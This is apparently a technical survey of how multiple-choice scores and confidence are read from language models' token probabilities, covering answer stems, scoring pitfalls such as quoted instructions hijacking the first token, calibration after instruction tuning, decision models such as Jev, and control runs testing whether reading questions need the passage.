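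A score can also miss the model's answer because the probabilities are read too early. In *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), Llama 2 always began its reply with a space token and Gemma 7B usually began with "Answer:", so the option letter was the second or third token. Gemma 7B scored 30.2% on MMLU by its first token and 50.8% by its written answers. Reading the later token made the choices slightly more stable when the prompt changed, but still less stable than the written answers. For the two models whose first tokens and written answers disagreed on more than half the questions, the written answers also had less letter bias than first-token choices corrected with PriDe.

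### Errors in reading written answers

Working out which option a written reply chose can produce its own errors. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) compared three automatic methods with human readings of 1,000 replies to MMLU questions, written by eight models with up to 8 billion parameters. One method compared letter probabilities, one searched the reply for patterns such as "The answer is", and one used xFinder, a language model trained to extract answers. The table gives Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, with 100 as perfect agreement.

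| Prompt | Letter probabilities | Search patterns | xFinder (8B) | Between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No format instruction | 74.7 | 90.7 | 95.8 | 98.2 |
| Reason before answering | not applicable | 84.3 | 89.7 | 97.0 |
| Required answer format | 94.1 | 97.9 | 98.4 | 98.7 |
| Solved examples | 90.4 | 97.3 | 97.3 | 100.0 |

All the methods work well when the prompt fixes the format, but less well when the model writes freely. When the models reasoned before answering, the search patterns found no answer in 8.2% of replies and gave an average accuracy of 57.6%, compared with 60.3% with xFinder.

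Search patterns make scores too low when they miss answers, but xFinder can make scores too high by extracting answers from replies that give no clear one. Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 replies whose reasoning supported one option and whose last line named another. The 8-billion-parameter xFinder marked only 1.9% of them as having no valid answer. They also gave it deliberately ambiguous replies to science questions from ARC. For one such reply, it returned a letter 68% of the time, and 82% of those letters were correct. It was apparently solving the questions itself, so the tested model would get credit for xFinder's correct answers.

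For a reading test, the model's written answer is a good check on the letter score if the prompt asks for a short, fixed format. If the replies are longer, the evaluator should also check a sample of them by hand.

### Answer stems

An answer stem is text that the evaluator places at the start of the model's reply, just after the marker that opens the model's turn, so that the next token has to be the answer. The model continues from the stem as if it had written it. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) uses stems to address two problems. In misalignment, the most probable first token is not an option at all. In misinterpretation, it is a valid option letter but has another meaning, like the "A" in "A possible answer could be C".

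Their main stem was "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". They measured how often this stem made a valid letter the most probable token in the whole vocabulary, and how it affected accuracy when they compared only the letters.

| Model | Valid letter most probable, MMLU: no stem | With stem | RACE accuracy: no stem | With stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5% | 99.3% | 78.1% | 83.2% |
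| Qwen 2 7B | 85.9% | 97.0% | 87.0% | 86.7% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 27.6% | 61.9% | 82.7% | 83.1% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.7% | 41.2% | 73.3% | 73.4% |

The stem greatly increased the share of valid letters, but RACE accuracy barely changed for three of these models. Letter probabilities can evidently rank the options well even when the model's most probable next token is not a letter. Without a stem, Llama 3.1 8B scored 63.1% on MMLU by its letter probabilities, although a letter was its most probable token on only 9.5% of questions. But the ranking can also be badly wrong. Gemma 2 9B scored 49.5% on RACE without the stem and 86.3% with it, and an evaluator who saw only the lower score could not tell from it that the model could read much better.

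Stems also improved calibration. ECE with adaptive bins fell for all four models in the table on all four datasets, for example from 0.206 to 0.129 for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU. The Brier score improved in 14 of the 16 cases and got slightly worse in the other two.

Asking for a bare letter in the prompt was less dependable than using the stem. The instruction lowered Zephyr 7B's accuracy on RACE from 86.5% to 72.3%, while the stem raised it to 87.3%. Phi-4 was an exception, scoring higher with the instruction (77.5%) than with the stem (73.4%).

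### A forecast scored in the wrong place

The most detailed study of this problem is *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It concerns a forecast about a reading test, and the experiment has three stages:

1. A model reads a passage from the high-school part of RACE and writes a note of at most 32 words, without seeing the question.
2. The same model, now shown only the note, answers the multiple-choice question.
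3. The same model sees the note and the full question, and forecasts how many of 100 such readers would answer correctly. It has to choose 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90.

The researchers turned the probabilities of the five numbers into a single forecast by taking their weighted average:

forecast = (0.1 × *P*(10) + 0.3 × *P*(30) + … + 0.9 × *P*(90)) / (*P*(10) + *P*(30) + … + *P*(90))

They then compared the forecast with whether the model had actually answered correctly from its note.

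The forecasting prompt asks for a forecast after quoting the full test question, including its closing instruction, "Answer with exactly one of: A, B, C, D." In one example, Qwen3-4B gave the letter A a probability of almost exactly 1 at the start of its reply, and the five forecast numbers had a combined probability of about 5 trillionths. When the researchers let the model write freely, it answered the quoted question first, writing "A", and then gave its forecast, "50", on a new line. The scoring program read the numbers' probabilities at the first token and rescaled those 5 trillionths into what looked like a normal forecast.

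An answer letter was the most probable token on all 240 passages for Qwen3-4B, on 233 for Qwen3-8B and on 239 for Qwen3-14B. Guo and colleagues then added the stem "Out of 100 such readers, about " and read the same five numbers after it.

| | Start of the reply | After the stem |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, average of three Qwen3 models | 0.493 | 0.615 |
| AUROC, Llama 3 8B | 0.523 | 0.604 |
| Brier score, average of three Qwen3 models | 0.475 | 0.254 |
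| Brier score, Llama 3 8B | 0.264 | 0.252 |

At the original position, the Qwen3 forecasts distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Adding the stem raised their average AUROC by 0.122 (95% confidence interval 0.045 to 0.199), though the gain for Qwen3-14B alone could be due to chance.

The original Brier score was poor because the rescaled forecasts were far too pessimistic. The most probable number was 10 on 223, 236 and 187 of the 240 passages for the three models, although they answered about two-thirds of the questions correctly. The stem removed most of this error, but always forecasting 0.5 would still have done slightly better, with a Brier score of 0.250. Always forecasting each Qwen3 model's actual success rate would have averaged 0.215. The repaired forecasts contain some information about which answers are right, but they are too inaccurate to take at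 face value as probabilities.

### Tracing the failure to the quoted instruction

Guo and colleagues tested whether Qwen3-4B was copying an answer from the note by giving it 60 notes about unrelated passages, which could not contain the answer. A letter was still the most probable token for 58 of them.

They next deleted only the quoted instruction to answer with a letter. On 64 items, the share with a letter as the most probable token fell from over 95% to zero for all three Qwen3 models, and from 72% to 2% for SmolLM2, a small model from Hugging Face. When they deleted the list of options but kept the instruction, the share for the Qwen3 models was still between 67% and 89%. The instruction was therefore the main reason a letter was the most probable token for these models. For Phi-3 Mini, deleting the instruction only halved the share, and deleting the options as well reduced it to zero.

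Deleting the instruction also raised the median option mass above 0.9998 for the Qwen3 models, about as high as with the stem. But the average AUROC was 0.565, compared with 0.616 with the stem in the same run. As with full-text scoring, a high option mass did not guarantee a good measurement.

The written forecasts did even worse. Guo and colleagues let the models reply freely and used the first permitted number in each reply. Averaged over the Qwen3 models and Llama 3 8B, the AUROC was 0.536, compared with 0.613 for the probabilities after the stem. Qwen3-14B wrote "70" on 232 of the 240 passages, so its written forecasts could hardly separate easy items from hard ones. The probabilities can differ between passages even when the written number is the same, which is probably why they were more informative.

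Rewording the prompt can also help. Another language model wrote two new versions from a description of the task, and none of the eight models tested started most of its replies with an answer letter under either version. Marking where the quoted question began and ended and asking the model not to answer it worked less well. With Qwen3-4B, 43 of 64 items still had an option mass below 0.5 after that change, compared with two when the stem was used.

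An ordinary reading-test prompt contains only one question, so the model has no second instruction to follow by mistake. In the same study, the Qwen3 models' letter scores matched their written answers on every reading question where the written answer named a letter. The risk of following the wrong instruction is greater when a prompt quotes a question to ask something else about it, as prompts that ask for a confidence rating or a grade often do.

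### P(True) in lm-polygraph

P(True) measures a model's confidence by showing it its own answer and asking whether the answer is true. The software library lm-polygraph includes this measure in 23 of its 30 ready-made evaluation set-ups. Its prompt quotes the original question, gives the model's answer, and offers the choices "(A) True" and "(B) False". The library reads the probability of the word "True" at the start of the reply.

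Guo and colleagues tested this on 500 questions from MMLU and 500 from TriviaQA, a short-answer trivia set. On MMLU, the most probable token was an answer letter on 387, 496 and 500 questions for the three Qwen3 models with their reasoning turned off. Many of these letters were C or D, which the true-or-false question doesn't offer. When they replaced the model's answer with a wrong one, the most probable token was the quoted question's correct answer, C or D, on 102, 132 and 80 questions, so the models were answering that question again. On TriviaQA, which has no lettered options, the models were usually about to write "(A" or "(B", but the library checked for a word instead of a label.

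The next table gives the AUROC for separating the models' right answers from their wrong ones, averaged over the three Qwen3 models.

| Confidence score | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "True" (library default) | 0.503 | 0.473 |
| "True" rescaled against "False", same position | 0.660 | 0.860 |
| "(A" rescaled against "(B", same position | 0.563 | 0.857 |
| "A" rescaled against "B", after a stem | 0.632 | 0.868 |

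The default is no better than chance on MMLU and slightly worse than chance on TriviaQA. Dividing the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False" fixes most of this without a stem, even though the median combined probability on MMLU was about one ten-billionth or less.

The probability of "True" is the option mass multiplied by the share of it that falls on "True". Suppose one answer has an option mass of 10<sup>−12</sup> with 90% on "True", and another has 10<sup>−10</sup> with 20% on "True". The default score is about 22 times higher for the second answer, although "True" has a larger share of the option mass for the first. For Qwen3-4B on MMLU, the share alone had an AUROC of 0.674, but right answers tended to have a lower option mass, and the product had an AUROC of only 0.423.

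Rescaling worked here but failed for the forecasts. A tiny option mass is therefore a warning that the score may be meaningless, but only a comparison with known answers can show whether it is. The default can even do well by luck. For Llama 3 8B on MMLU, the default had an AUROC of 0.659, compared with 0.597 after the stem, though the difference could be due to chance.

The same confusion can affect graders that read a written reply. In some set-ups of OpenCompass, an evaluation toolkit, a judge model sees a multiple-choice question and a candidate answer, and replies A for "correct" or B for "incorrect". Guo and colleagues used Llama 3 8B as the judge on MMLU. When the right option had the same letter as the wrong verdict, the judge gave that verdict in 44 of 500 calls. After they moved the right option to C or D, the judge gave the wrong verdict in 1 of 500 calls.

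### A procedure for checking a score

Guo and colleagues end with six checks, which an evaluator can run on a few dozen items before a full test.

1. Measure the option mass on every item. Tokenize each option as a continuation of the complete prompt, including everything the chat template adds, and add up the probabilities of the options' different first tokens. The sign of trouble is a median below 0.5, which means that most of the probability lies elsewhere on at least half the items. That threshold is a convention. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) flags results below 0.90, while Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, a study of how models pick random numbers, sets the limit at 0.10. The lowest values matter as well as the median. With the forecasting stem, Mistral 7B had a median of 0.99, but on one item the option mass was 0.002.

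2. Look at the most probable token in the whole vocabulary. A word such as "The" suggests a preamble, and a letter in place of a number suggests that the model is answering a quoted question. With a reasoning model, it may be the marker that opens the reasoning. Ansari found that Qwen3-0.6B gave this marker a probability of 0.99965 by default, leaving about 6 × 10<sup>−15</sup> for valid answers. Turning the reasoning off solves this, but the results may then not apply to the model as people normally use it.

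3. Let the model continue freely from the scored position, and read the replies. This reveals refusals, and letters that are not answers. Llama 3 8B's most probable token was "A" on 49 of the 64 forecasting items, which looks like the Qwen3 failure. In fact the model was starting remarks such as "A clever question!".

4. Confirm that the options begin with different tokens. If they all begin with the same space token, the option mass can be high while every option gets an identical score. This happened with G-Eval, a prompt for rating summaries from 1 to 5. Adding a space before each rating raised Qwen3-4B's option mass from about 0.00001 to 0.994, but the five ratings then shared a first token. A program that counts the shared token once for each option may also report an option mass above 1.

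5. Inspect the last characters of the prompt after the software has applied the chat template. The templates for Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B end without a space or line break, so the model often has to produce a space before it can give a number. A space was Mistral's most probable token on 30 of the 64 forecasting items, and adding the missing space put a digit first on 63. The ending also determines which form of an answer letter to score. After "Answer:", the letter with its space is usually right, but Qwen3's template ends in a line break. On reading questions there, Qwen3-4B had a median option mass of about 1 for bare letters and less than 10<sup>−11</sup> for letters with a space.

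6. Add an answer stem and repeat the other checks, because the stem changes the end of the prompt and may change the options' first tokens. The forecasting stem raised the median option mass from below 0.5 to above it for all nine models tested, but only to 0.53 for Falcon 7B. Cappelletti and colleagues' stem slightly reduced the share of valid letters for Mistral Nemo on SocialIQA, from 56.5% to 53.9%. If the stem passes the checks, compare accuracy and AUROC with and without it on questions whose answers are known.

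Commercial interfaces that return only the 20 most probable tokens still partly allow the first two checks. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning about fables, reports that GPT-4o's answer letters were consistently among those 20. When letters are missing, the software should flag the item rather than silently fill the gap. The pipeline in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) estimates missing letters from the leftover probability, and if it has no usable letter, it gives every option the same probability. On a four-option test, each option would then be recorded at 0.25, as if the model had actually assigned them equal probabilities.

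## How well option probabilities track correctness when the passage is given

Even when the prompt includes the whole passage, and so all the information needed to answer, a model's option probabilities can be far from its success rate. The size of the gap depends heavily on the model. Most research on this uses knowledge tests such as MMLU, and only a few studies measure calibration on reading tests.

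In 2021, Jiang and colleagues found that T5, BART and GPT-2 were poorly calibrated on question answering, but in 2022 Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration in large base models. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that calibration got worse after further training. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* points out that OpenAI did not examine how the probabilities had changed.

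### Instruction tuning and the chat template

Evaluators usually prompt an instruction-tuned model through a chat template, the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Poor calibration could therefore come from the template as well as from the training. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the two effects by testing six base models and their tuned versions on MMLU. They ran each tuned model both with the template and with the plain prompt used for the base model.

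| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned with template | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, plain prompt | ECE, tuned with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
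| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Further training raised ECE by 0.131 on average, and the template added another 0.027. For the two Llama models, though, the template raised ECE about as much as the training did. The total increase ranged from 0.05 for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.36 for Gemma 3 4B, and in each family the larger tuned model had the lower ECE.

These figures are safest to compare with one another, not with figures from other studies. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues say their measures cover all four options, but their Brier score of 0.416 for Gemma 3 4B is higher than a score calculated that way could be at 58% accuracy. It is almost the same as the model's error rate of about 0.42, and scoring only the chosen option would give that result if the model were nearly certain of every answer.

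Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite two possible causes from earlier research. The reward models that score replies during training tend to give higher scores to confident replies, whether or not they are right. Training on human preferences may also lead a model to concentrate its probability on one answer and leave too little for others that could be correct.

The same pattern appeared when the models rated an answer using P(True), a percentage or words such as "somewhat high". The base version had the lowest ECE in all 18 comparisons. In a further test, answers appeared in either the model's own turn or the user's turn. Each model rated all four options for every question, so most of the answers presented as its own were wrong. It still gave them higher confidence ratings than the same answers from a user, by an average of 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with percentages and 27 with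 words.

This suggests that a simple way to improve confidence ratings is to present the model's answer as if the user had proposed it. This doesn't apply to ordinary letter scoring, because the evaluator reads the option probabilities before the model has answered.

In *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026) compared 15 base models of up to 13 billion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions. One of their four datasets, CamChoice, contains 504 reading-test questions and the share of people who chose each option. They report that instruction tuning significantly worsened calibration. It also weakened the correlation between the models' uncertainty and people's, which was generally weak to moderate. A low option probability is therefore an unreliable sign that people would find a question hard.

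### Collapse onto one option

*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* examined the option probabilities of up to 20 models on four tests of knowledge and reasoning. After instruction tuning, many models put nearly all their probability on one letter, whatever the question. Mistral's models were the main exception. Calibration error was higher on tests that need several steps of reasoning than on tests of factual recall.

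An evaluator can correct ordinary overconfidence as long as answers with higher probabilities are still more likely to be right. After a collapse, nearly every answer has the same probability, so correction may no longer be possible. A reliability diagram may not distinguish these cases, because 0.99 and 0.9999 fall into the same bin.

Reasoning models write out a chain of reasoning before the evaluator reads the letter probabilities. If the reasoning ends with "the ferry sailed at two, so the answer is C", the probability of C will be close to 1, even if the model would have divided its probability equally among the options before reasoning.

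Among the reasoning models in the study, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral reached one option early in their reasoning, and their probabilities became concentrated on it. The DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models generated longer discussions of several options. Their probabilities stayed more spread out, and their calibration was about as good as that of base models, or better.

The researchers suspect that the developers' training methods explain the difference, but they had no access to those methods. Two details of the study make developers harder to compare. The DeepSeek models were versions of Llama and Qwen trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1, so more than one developer had shaped them. Magistral often failed to finish its reasoning, so the researchers cut it off and added a sentence saying that it should now respond with a single letter. Its collapsed probabilities may be partly due to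 this change.

For long answers with reasoning, the study found only one well-calibrated measure of confidence, the agreement between repeated answers. The researchers sampled ten responses about each option and used the share that reached the same verdict. This method takes ten times as much computation as a single response, and it gives high confidence to any mistake the model makes consistently.

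### Ranking answers with miscalibrated probabilities

Poorly calibrated probabilities can still help an evaluator find likely errors. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice datasets, none of them a passage-reading test. They let each model write its answer and recorded the probability of the letter it chose. Most models were clearly overconfident, but right answers usually had higher probabilities than wrong ones. The table shows averages for six of the models.

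| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 0.616 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 0.599 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.6% | 0.712 |
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 0.518 |

More accurate models generally had a higher AUROC, which measures how well their probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.83 across the 14 models. But Mixtral and SOLAR had much lower AUROCs than Llama 3 8B, even though they were more accurate. An evaluator can't reliably infer how useful a model's probabilities will be from its accuracy alone.

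Plaut and colleagues reported no correlation between accuracy and calibration error, and concluded that calibration does not improve as models become more capable. Their evidence is fairly weak. The correlation in their sample was −0.21, and with only 14 models, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.4. A value of −0.7 would mean that more accurate models are much better calibrated. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' results, the larger and more accurate tuned model was better calibrated in all three families.

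### Accuracy and calibration on reading tests

Some companies now sell decision models, which return option probabilities and never write text. Jev, from TypeSafe AI, has the most published tests. A user sends it a text and one or more questions. Depending on the type of question, Jev returns a probability for each option on a list, the probability that the answer is "yes", or a position on a rating scale. TypeSafe AI describes these probabilities as calibrated. The company has not disclosed Jev's size, architecture or training data.

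In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) ran Jev on 37 datasets without worked examples. They sent the same requests to two instruction-tuned open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and the smaller Gemma-4-E4B, with reasoning turned off. They took these two models' next-token probabilities for the option labels and rescaled them. The median option mass was above 0.99 for both models, so rescaling changed little. The table gives the results for three reading tests, with MMLU for comparison.

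| Dataset | Jev: accuracy | ECE | Qwen3.8-27B: accuracy | ECE | Gemma-4-E4B: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 91.3% | 0.043 | 87.6% | 0.090 | 82.2% | 0.162 |
| Belebele, 122 language variants | 86.7% | 0.015 | 77.8% | 0.081 | 68.4% | 0.245 |
| PubMedQA | 78.7% | 0.129 | 73.2% | 0.124 | 67.2% | 0.288 |
| MMLU | 91.8% | 0.025 | 81.7% | 0.045 | 67.4% | 0.241 |

Giving the models the passage did not make their probabilities more trustworthy. Qwen's calibration error was higher on all three reading tests than on MMLU, a knowledge test. Jev and Gemma each had a lower error than on MMLU for one reading test and a higher error for the other two. Measuring calibration on a knowledge test is therefore a poor substitute for measuring it on the reading test itself.

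The results also show that instruction tuning does not always ruin calibration. Qwen3.8-27B is instruction-tuned and answered through chat prompts, yet its calibration error on MMLU was only 0.045. Gemma was far too confident, with an average confidence of 93.6% and an accuracy of 72.8% across all the datasets with lists of options.

All three models had their lowest accuracy and their highest calibration error on PubMedQA. Across datasets, Jev's calibration error tended to be higher where its accuracy was lower. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy on 20 of the 22 datasets with lists of options, so its calibration error of 0.129 on PubMedQA probably comes mostly from overconfidence. The "maybe" label may also contribute to the error, because deciding whether a study was inconclusive involves judgement.

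Unlike the other figures, the BoolQ figures compare the probability of "yes" with how often "yes" is right. This can reveal errors that are missed when only the chosen option's probability is checked. In the earlier example, the model whose "yes" deserved more trust than its "no" has an ECE of 0 for the chosen option but 0.10 for the probability of "yes".

On eight datasets of single yes/no questions, Jev's probability of "yes" averaged 0.465, while "yes" was right 51.8% of the time. Counting only probabilities above 0.5 as "yes" will therefore miss some correct "yes" answers. Good calibration on one kind of yes/no question also does not guarantee it on another. Deußer and colleagues also tested the models on whether a document supports a claim, and Jev's calibration error there was 0.128, about three times its error on BoolQ, while Qwen's was 0.202.

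Jev's calibration advantage looks smaller when every dataset counts equally. Averaged over 33 datasets, Jev's ECE was 0.074, Qwen's was 0.075 and Gemma's was 0.184. An evaluator who can run a model like Qwen may not need a specialised product to get usable probabilities.

Qwen's probabilities were also nearly as useful as Jev's for identifying reliable answers. When Deußer and colleagues kept only the most confident half of the Belebele answers, Jev got 98.7% right and Qwen 97.7%, although Qwen's calibration error on the full set was more than five times as high as Jev's. On PubMedQA, keeping the most confident half raised Jev's accuracy from 78.7% to 93.6%.

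Anyone using Jev should check which figure they are reading. As well as the option probabilities, Jev returns a value called confidence, calculated as

(*K* × *p*<sub>max</sub> − 1) / (*K* − 1)

where *K* is the number of options and *p*<sub>max</sub> is the highest probability. It is 0 when all the options are equally probable. For the ferry item's 0.72, it would be (4 × 0.72 − 1) / 3 = 0.63. This value works for ranking answers to questions with the same number of options, but it is not an estimate of how often they are right.

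Jev may have seen some of MMLU's questions in training. It answered 94.3% of the calculation-heavy questions correctly, compared with 91.3% of the others, even though it doesn't write out any steps and TypeSafe AI lists arithmetic among its weaknesses. Both open models did worse on the calculation questions than on the others. Jev's accuracy did not change when the options were moved to different letters, so it had not simply memorised the correct letters. Deußer and colleagues consider exposure to the questions the most plausible explanation for Jev's results on the calculation questions, and they advise caution about its results on other well-known English tests. If Jev also saw BoolQ in training, its accuracy and calibration there could be better than on new passages.

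### Differences between languages

The Belebele results combine 122 language variants, and Jev's accuracy varied widely among them. Jev answered 97.2% of the English questions correctly. The median across all variants was 91.1%, but ten were below 70%, and Nigerian Fulfulde was lowest at 37.4%, compared with 25% for guessing. Jev's accuracy on a topic-classification test ranked the languages in a similar order, so the low scores seem to come from Jev's weakness in those languages rather than from the reading questions.

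Deußer and colleagues report calibration only for all the languages combined, so overconfidence in rare languages could cancel out underconfidence in widely spoken ones, just as it can when datasets are pooled.

Another of their tests suggests this may be happening. AfriXNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, in English, French and 16 African languages. Jev's accuracy was 90.5% in English and between 33.8% and 70.3% in the African languages. Its overall calibration error was 0.165, which is 11 times its error on Belebele. The tasks also differ, so the comparison can't prove that the languages caused the higher error.

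Pooling languages may also inflate the accuracy of the most confident half of answers, since the discarded half could be mostly questions in languages the models handle poorly. Deußer and colleagues have published all the models' responses, so other researchers can calculate calibration and AUROC for each language without paying for new requests.

### Long patient records

The passages in these tests are short, but Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, used patient records of up to 26,739 tokens. They tested 14 models on 1,664 questions about 183 people who had been screened or treated for breast cancer. When the models wrote their answers freely, four of them scored between 94.8% and 95.3%, and the differences among the top models were not statistically significant.

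Turning the questions into a multiple-choice test let the researchers compare option probabilities with correctness. Accuracy was similar in this format, but calibration varied considerably between models. The researchers conclude that a hospital choosing a model should consider its calibration as well as its accuracy. An overall accuracy figure isn't enough either, because in the free-text results, accuracy on whether a patient had received treatment before surgery ranged from 4.7% to 98.7% depending on the model.

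Free-text accuracy also varied with record length and numerical precision. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy was 96.4% on the shortest quarter of the records and 93.8% on the longest, though the patients and questions also differed. Storing the same model's parameters in 8-bit form to save memory reduced its accuracy from 95.3% to 65.1%, while the more compressed 4-bit form gave 92.1%. Calibration measured at one precision may not apply at another, so evaluators should measure it on the exact version they plan to use.

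### Tests with a known probability

Calibration can't show whether a probability of 0.8 was correct for a particular question. *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (Porcedda, 2026) introduces a dataset, Sys1Cal-v1, to test individual probabilities directly. Each item contains enough information to calculate the probability that a statement is true. For example, if a box holds 800 objects called zors and 200 called nifs, the probability of drawing a zor at random is 0.8.

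The dataset has 92 such problems in 365 versions, which present the information as prose, tables, counts or ratios. Porcedda put each item to Jev in three ways: as a yes/no question, as a choice between "True" and "False", and as a rating on a ten-level scale from "Completely false" to "Completely true". SemIf, an open-source model, answered only the "True"/"False" choice.

| Type of answer | Average error in the probability | Average difference between equivalent versions |
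|---|---|---|
| Jev, yes/no | 0.082 | 0.044 |
| Jev, ten-level scale | 0.114 | 0.066 |
| Jev, choice of True or False | 0.236 | 0.100 |
| SemIf, choice of True or False | 0.371 | 0.117 |

Jev's choice probabilities were much less accurate than its yes/no probabilities, given the same information. If the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, always answering 0.5 would give an average error of 0.25, about the same as Jev's error on choices. Jev's probability for "True" tended to be very high whenever the true probability was at least 0.5.

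The Sys1Cal-v1 results are consistent with Jev's low calibration error on Belebele. A Belebele passage determines which option is right, and the probability only needs to match how often Jev chooses correctly. In Sys1Cal-v1, the text itself leaves the answer uncertain. When the chance of drawing a zor is 0.6, "True" is the better choice, and a model trained to pick the best option may give it a probability well above 0.6. The Sys1Cal-v1 results are therefore more relevant to questions whose text makes an answer likely but not certain.

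Porcedda suggests that Jev divides its probability between "True", "False" and "uncertain", then drops the uncertain part and rescales the rest. If the three parts are *t*, *f* and *u*, the reported probability is

*P*(True) = *t* / (*t* + *f*)

With *t* = 0.400, *f* = 0.233 and *u* = 0.367, Jev would report 0.632 for "True". This is the same calculation as rescaling by the option mass, and it also leaves the remainder out of the result.

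Porcedda estimated the uncertain part from Jev's answers on the ten-level scale and used it to correct the choice probabilities, which reduced their average error from 0.236 to 0.120. But Porcedda fitted the correction to the same dataset, so it may work less well on others. Porcedda also acknowledges that the improvement doesn't prove that Jev has a hidden "uncertain" answer. A preference for the word "True" would push the probabilities in the same direction.

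### Questions with several right options

Option probabilities that sum to 1 are harder to interpret when more than one option is right. Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, tested this with Jev and two other decision models, Liquid AI's d1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions. One of the three datasets was HotpotQA, where each question comes with up to ten passages, two of which are needed to answer it. Munot asked the models to choose every passage that supported the answer.

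One question was which of two tennis players, Maria Sharapova or Chanda Rubin, was older. Answering it required two passages, one with each player's date of birth. All three models gave Rubin's passage a probability above 0.90 and Sharapova's a probability below 0.10. Someone who read these figures as the chance that each passage was relevant would discard Sharapova's passage, even though it was needed.

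Two different passages may not be equally useful, so Munot also gave the models five identical copies of one right option, distinguished only by random names. Each copy appeared in every position. A model with no preference would give each copy 0.20. The table shows the results for HotpotQA.

| Model | Average gap between the two right passages | Average gap between highest and lowest of five identical copies | Share of answers choosing the first copy |
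|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 60 points | 26 points | 66% |
| Liquid d1 | 55 points | 69 points | 98% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 57 points | 75 points | 98% |

Liquid d1 and GPT-6 Luna Decisions nearly always chose the first copy. Yet when a list contained only one right option, moving it from first to tenth place changed the accuracy of Jev and Liquid d1 by at most four points. Position seems to affect these models' choices most when nothing else favors one option, so a test that uses only questions with a single right answer can miss position bias.

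The same thing could happen in an ordinary reading test with a flawed question. If the ferry item also offered "In the early afternoon", two options would be right. An even split of probability between them would look like uncertainty, even if the model had interpreted the passage correctly, while putting nearly all the probability on "At two" would make it look as if the model had judged the other correct answer wrong. Adding the probabilities of all the acceptable options avoids both problems, but only if the answer key lists them.

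Even after lowering the threshold for accepting an option to the best value for each model and dataset (between 0.02 and 0.08), Munot recovered exactly the right set of options for only 34% to 64% of questions. Asking a separate yes/no question about each option removes the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1, but in most cases it recovered the exact set less often.

The yes/no probabilities also looked better calibrated than they were. Their ECE was between 0.03 and 0.09, but about half or more of the probabilities were below 0.1, mostly for options that were clearly wrong. Without those low probabilities, the ECE rose to between 0.08 and 0.18.

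Some of Munot's lists contained no right option. Jev and Liquid d1 still chose an option every time, with an average confidence between 0.49 and 0.87.

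## Testing whether the questions need the passage

A reading test measures reading only if the right answer depends on the passage. A model can answer many published questions without the passage, either from general knowledge or by ruling out options that could not be right. Even the ferry item has a small flaw of this kind. "When did the ferry leave on Tuesday?" implies that the ferry left, so a model without the passage can rule out "It did not leave" and guess among three options instead of four.

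Evaluators can measure the problem by running the same model on the same items with part of each item missing or replaced.

### Three control runs

| Run | What the model sees | What can lift the score above guessing |
|---|---|---|
| No passage | Question and options | General knowledge, memory of the item, options that the question rules out, cues in the wording of the options |
| Options alone | Options | Cues in the wording, memory of the item, a correct guess at the question |
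| Wrong passage | Question, options and another item's passage | The same as with no passage, unless the wrong passage misleads the model |

The gap between the first two runs shows how much the question contributes. The wrong-passage run keeps the usual prompt format, so it helps show whether a model did badly without the passage because it lacked the information or because the prompt was unfamiliar. Its score can fall below the no-passage score, since an option that repeats words from the wrong passage may gain probability. Liusie and colleagues mention random passages as an alternative but prefer to omit the passage, which they consider stricter. Most Belebele passages have two questions, so the evaluator has to check that the replacement is a different passage.

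If the answer can't be identified without the passage, a model should score about 25% on a four-option test in all three runs. With Belebele's 900 questions, chance would usually give a score between 22% and 28%. On BoolQ and PubMedQA, the baseline is the score from always answering "yes", which is 62% and 55% respectively. Giving the same answer every time can make a control score look impressive. *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* (2019) reports an example from a version of SQuAD in which almost half the questions have no answer. With whole parts of the input removed, the model still scored fairly well, but only because it predicted "no answer" every time.

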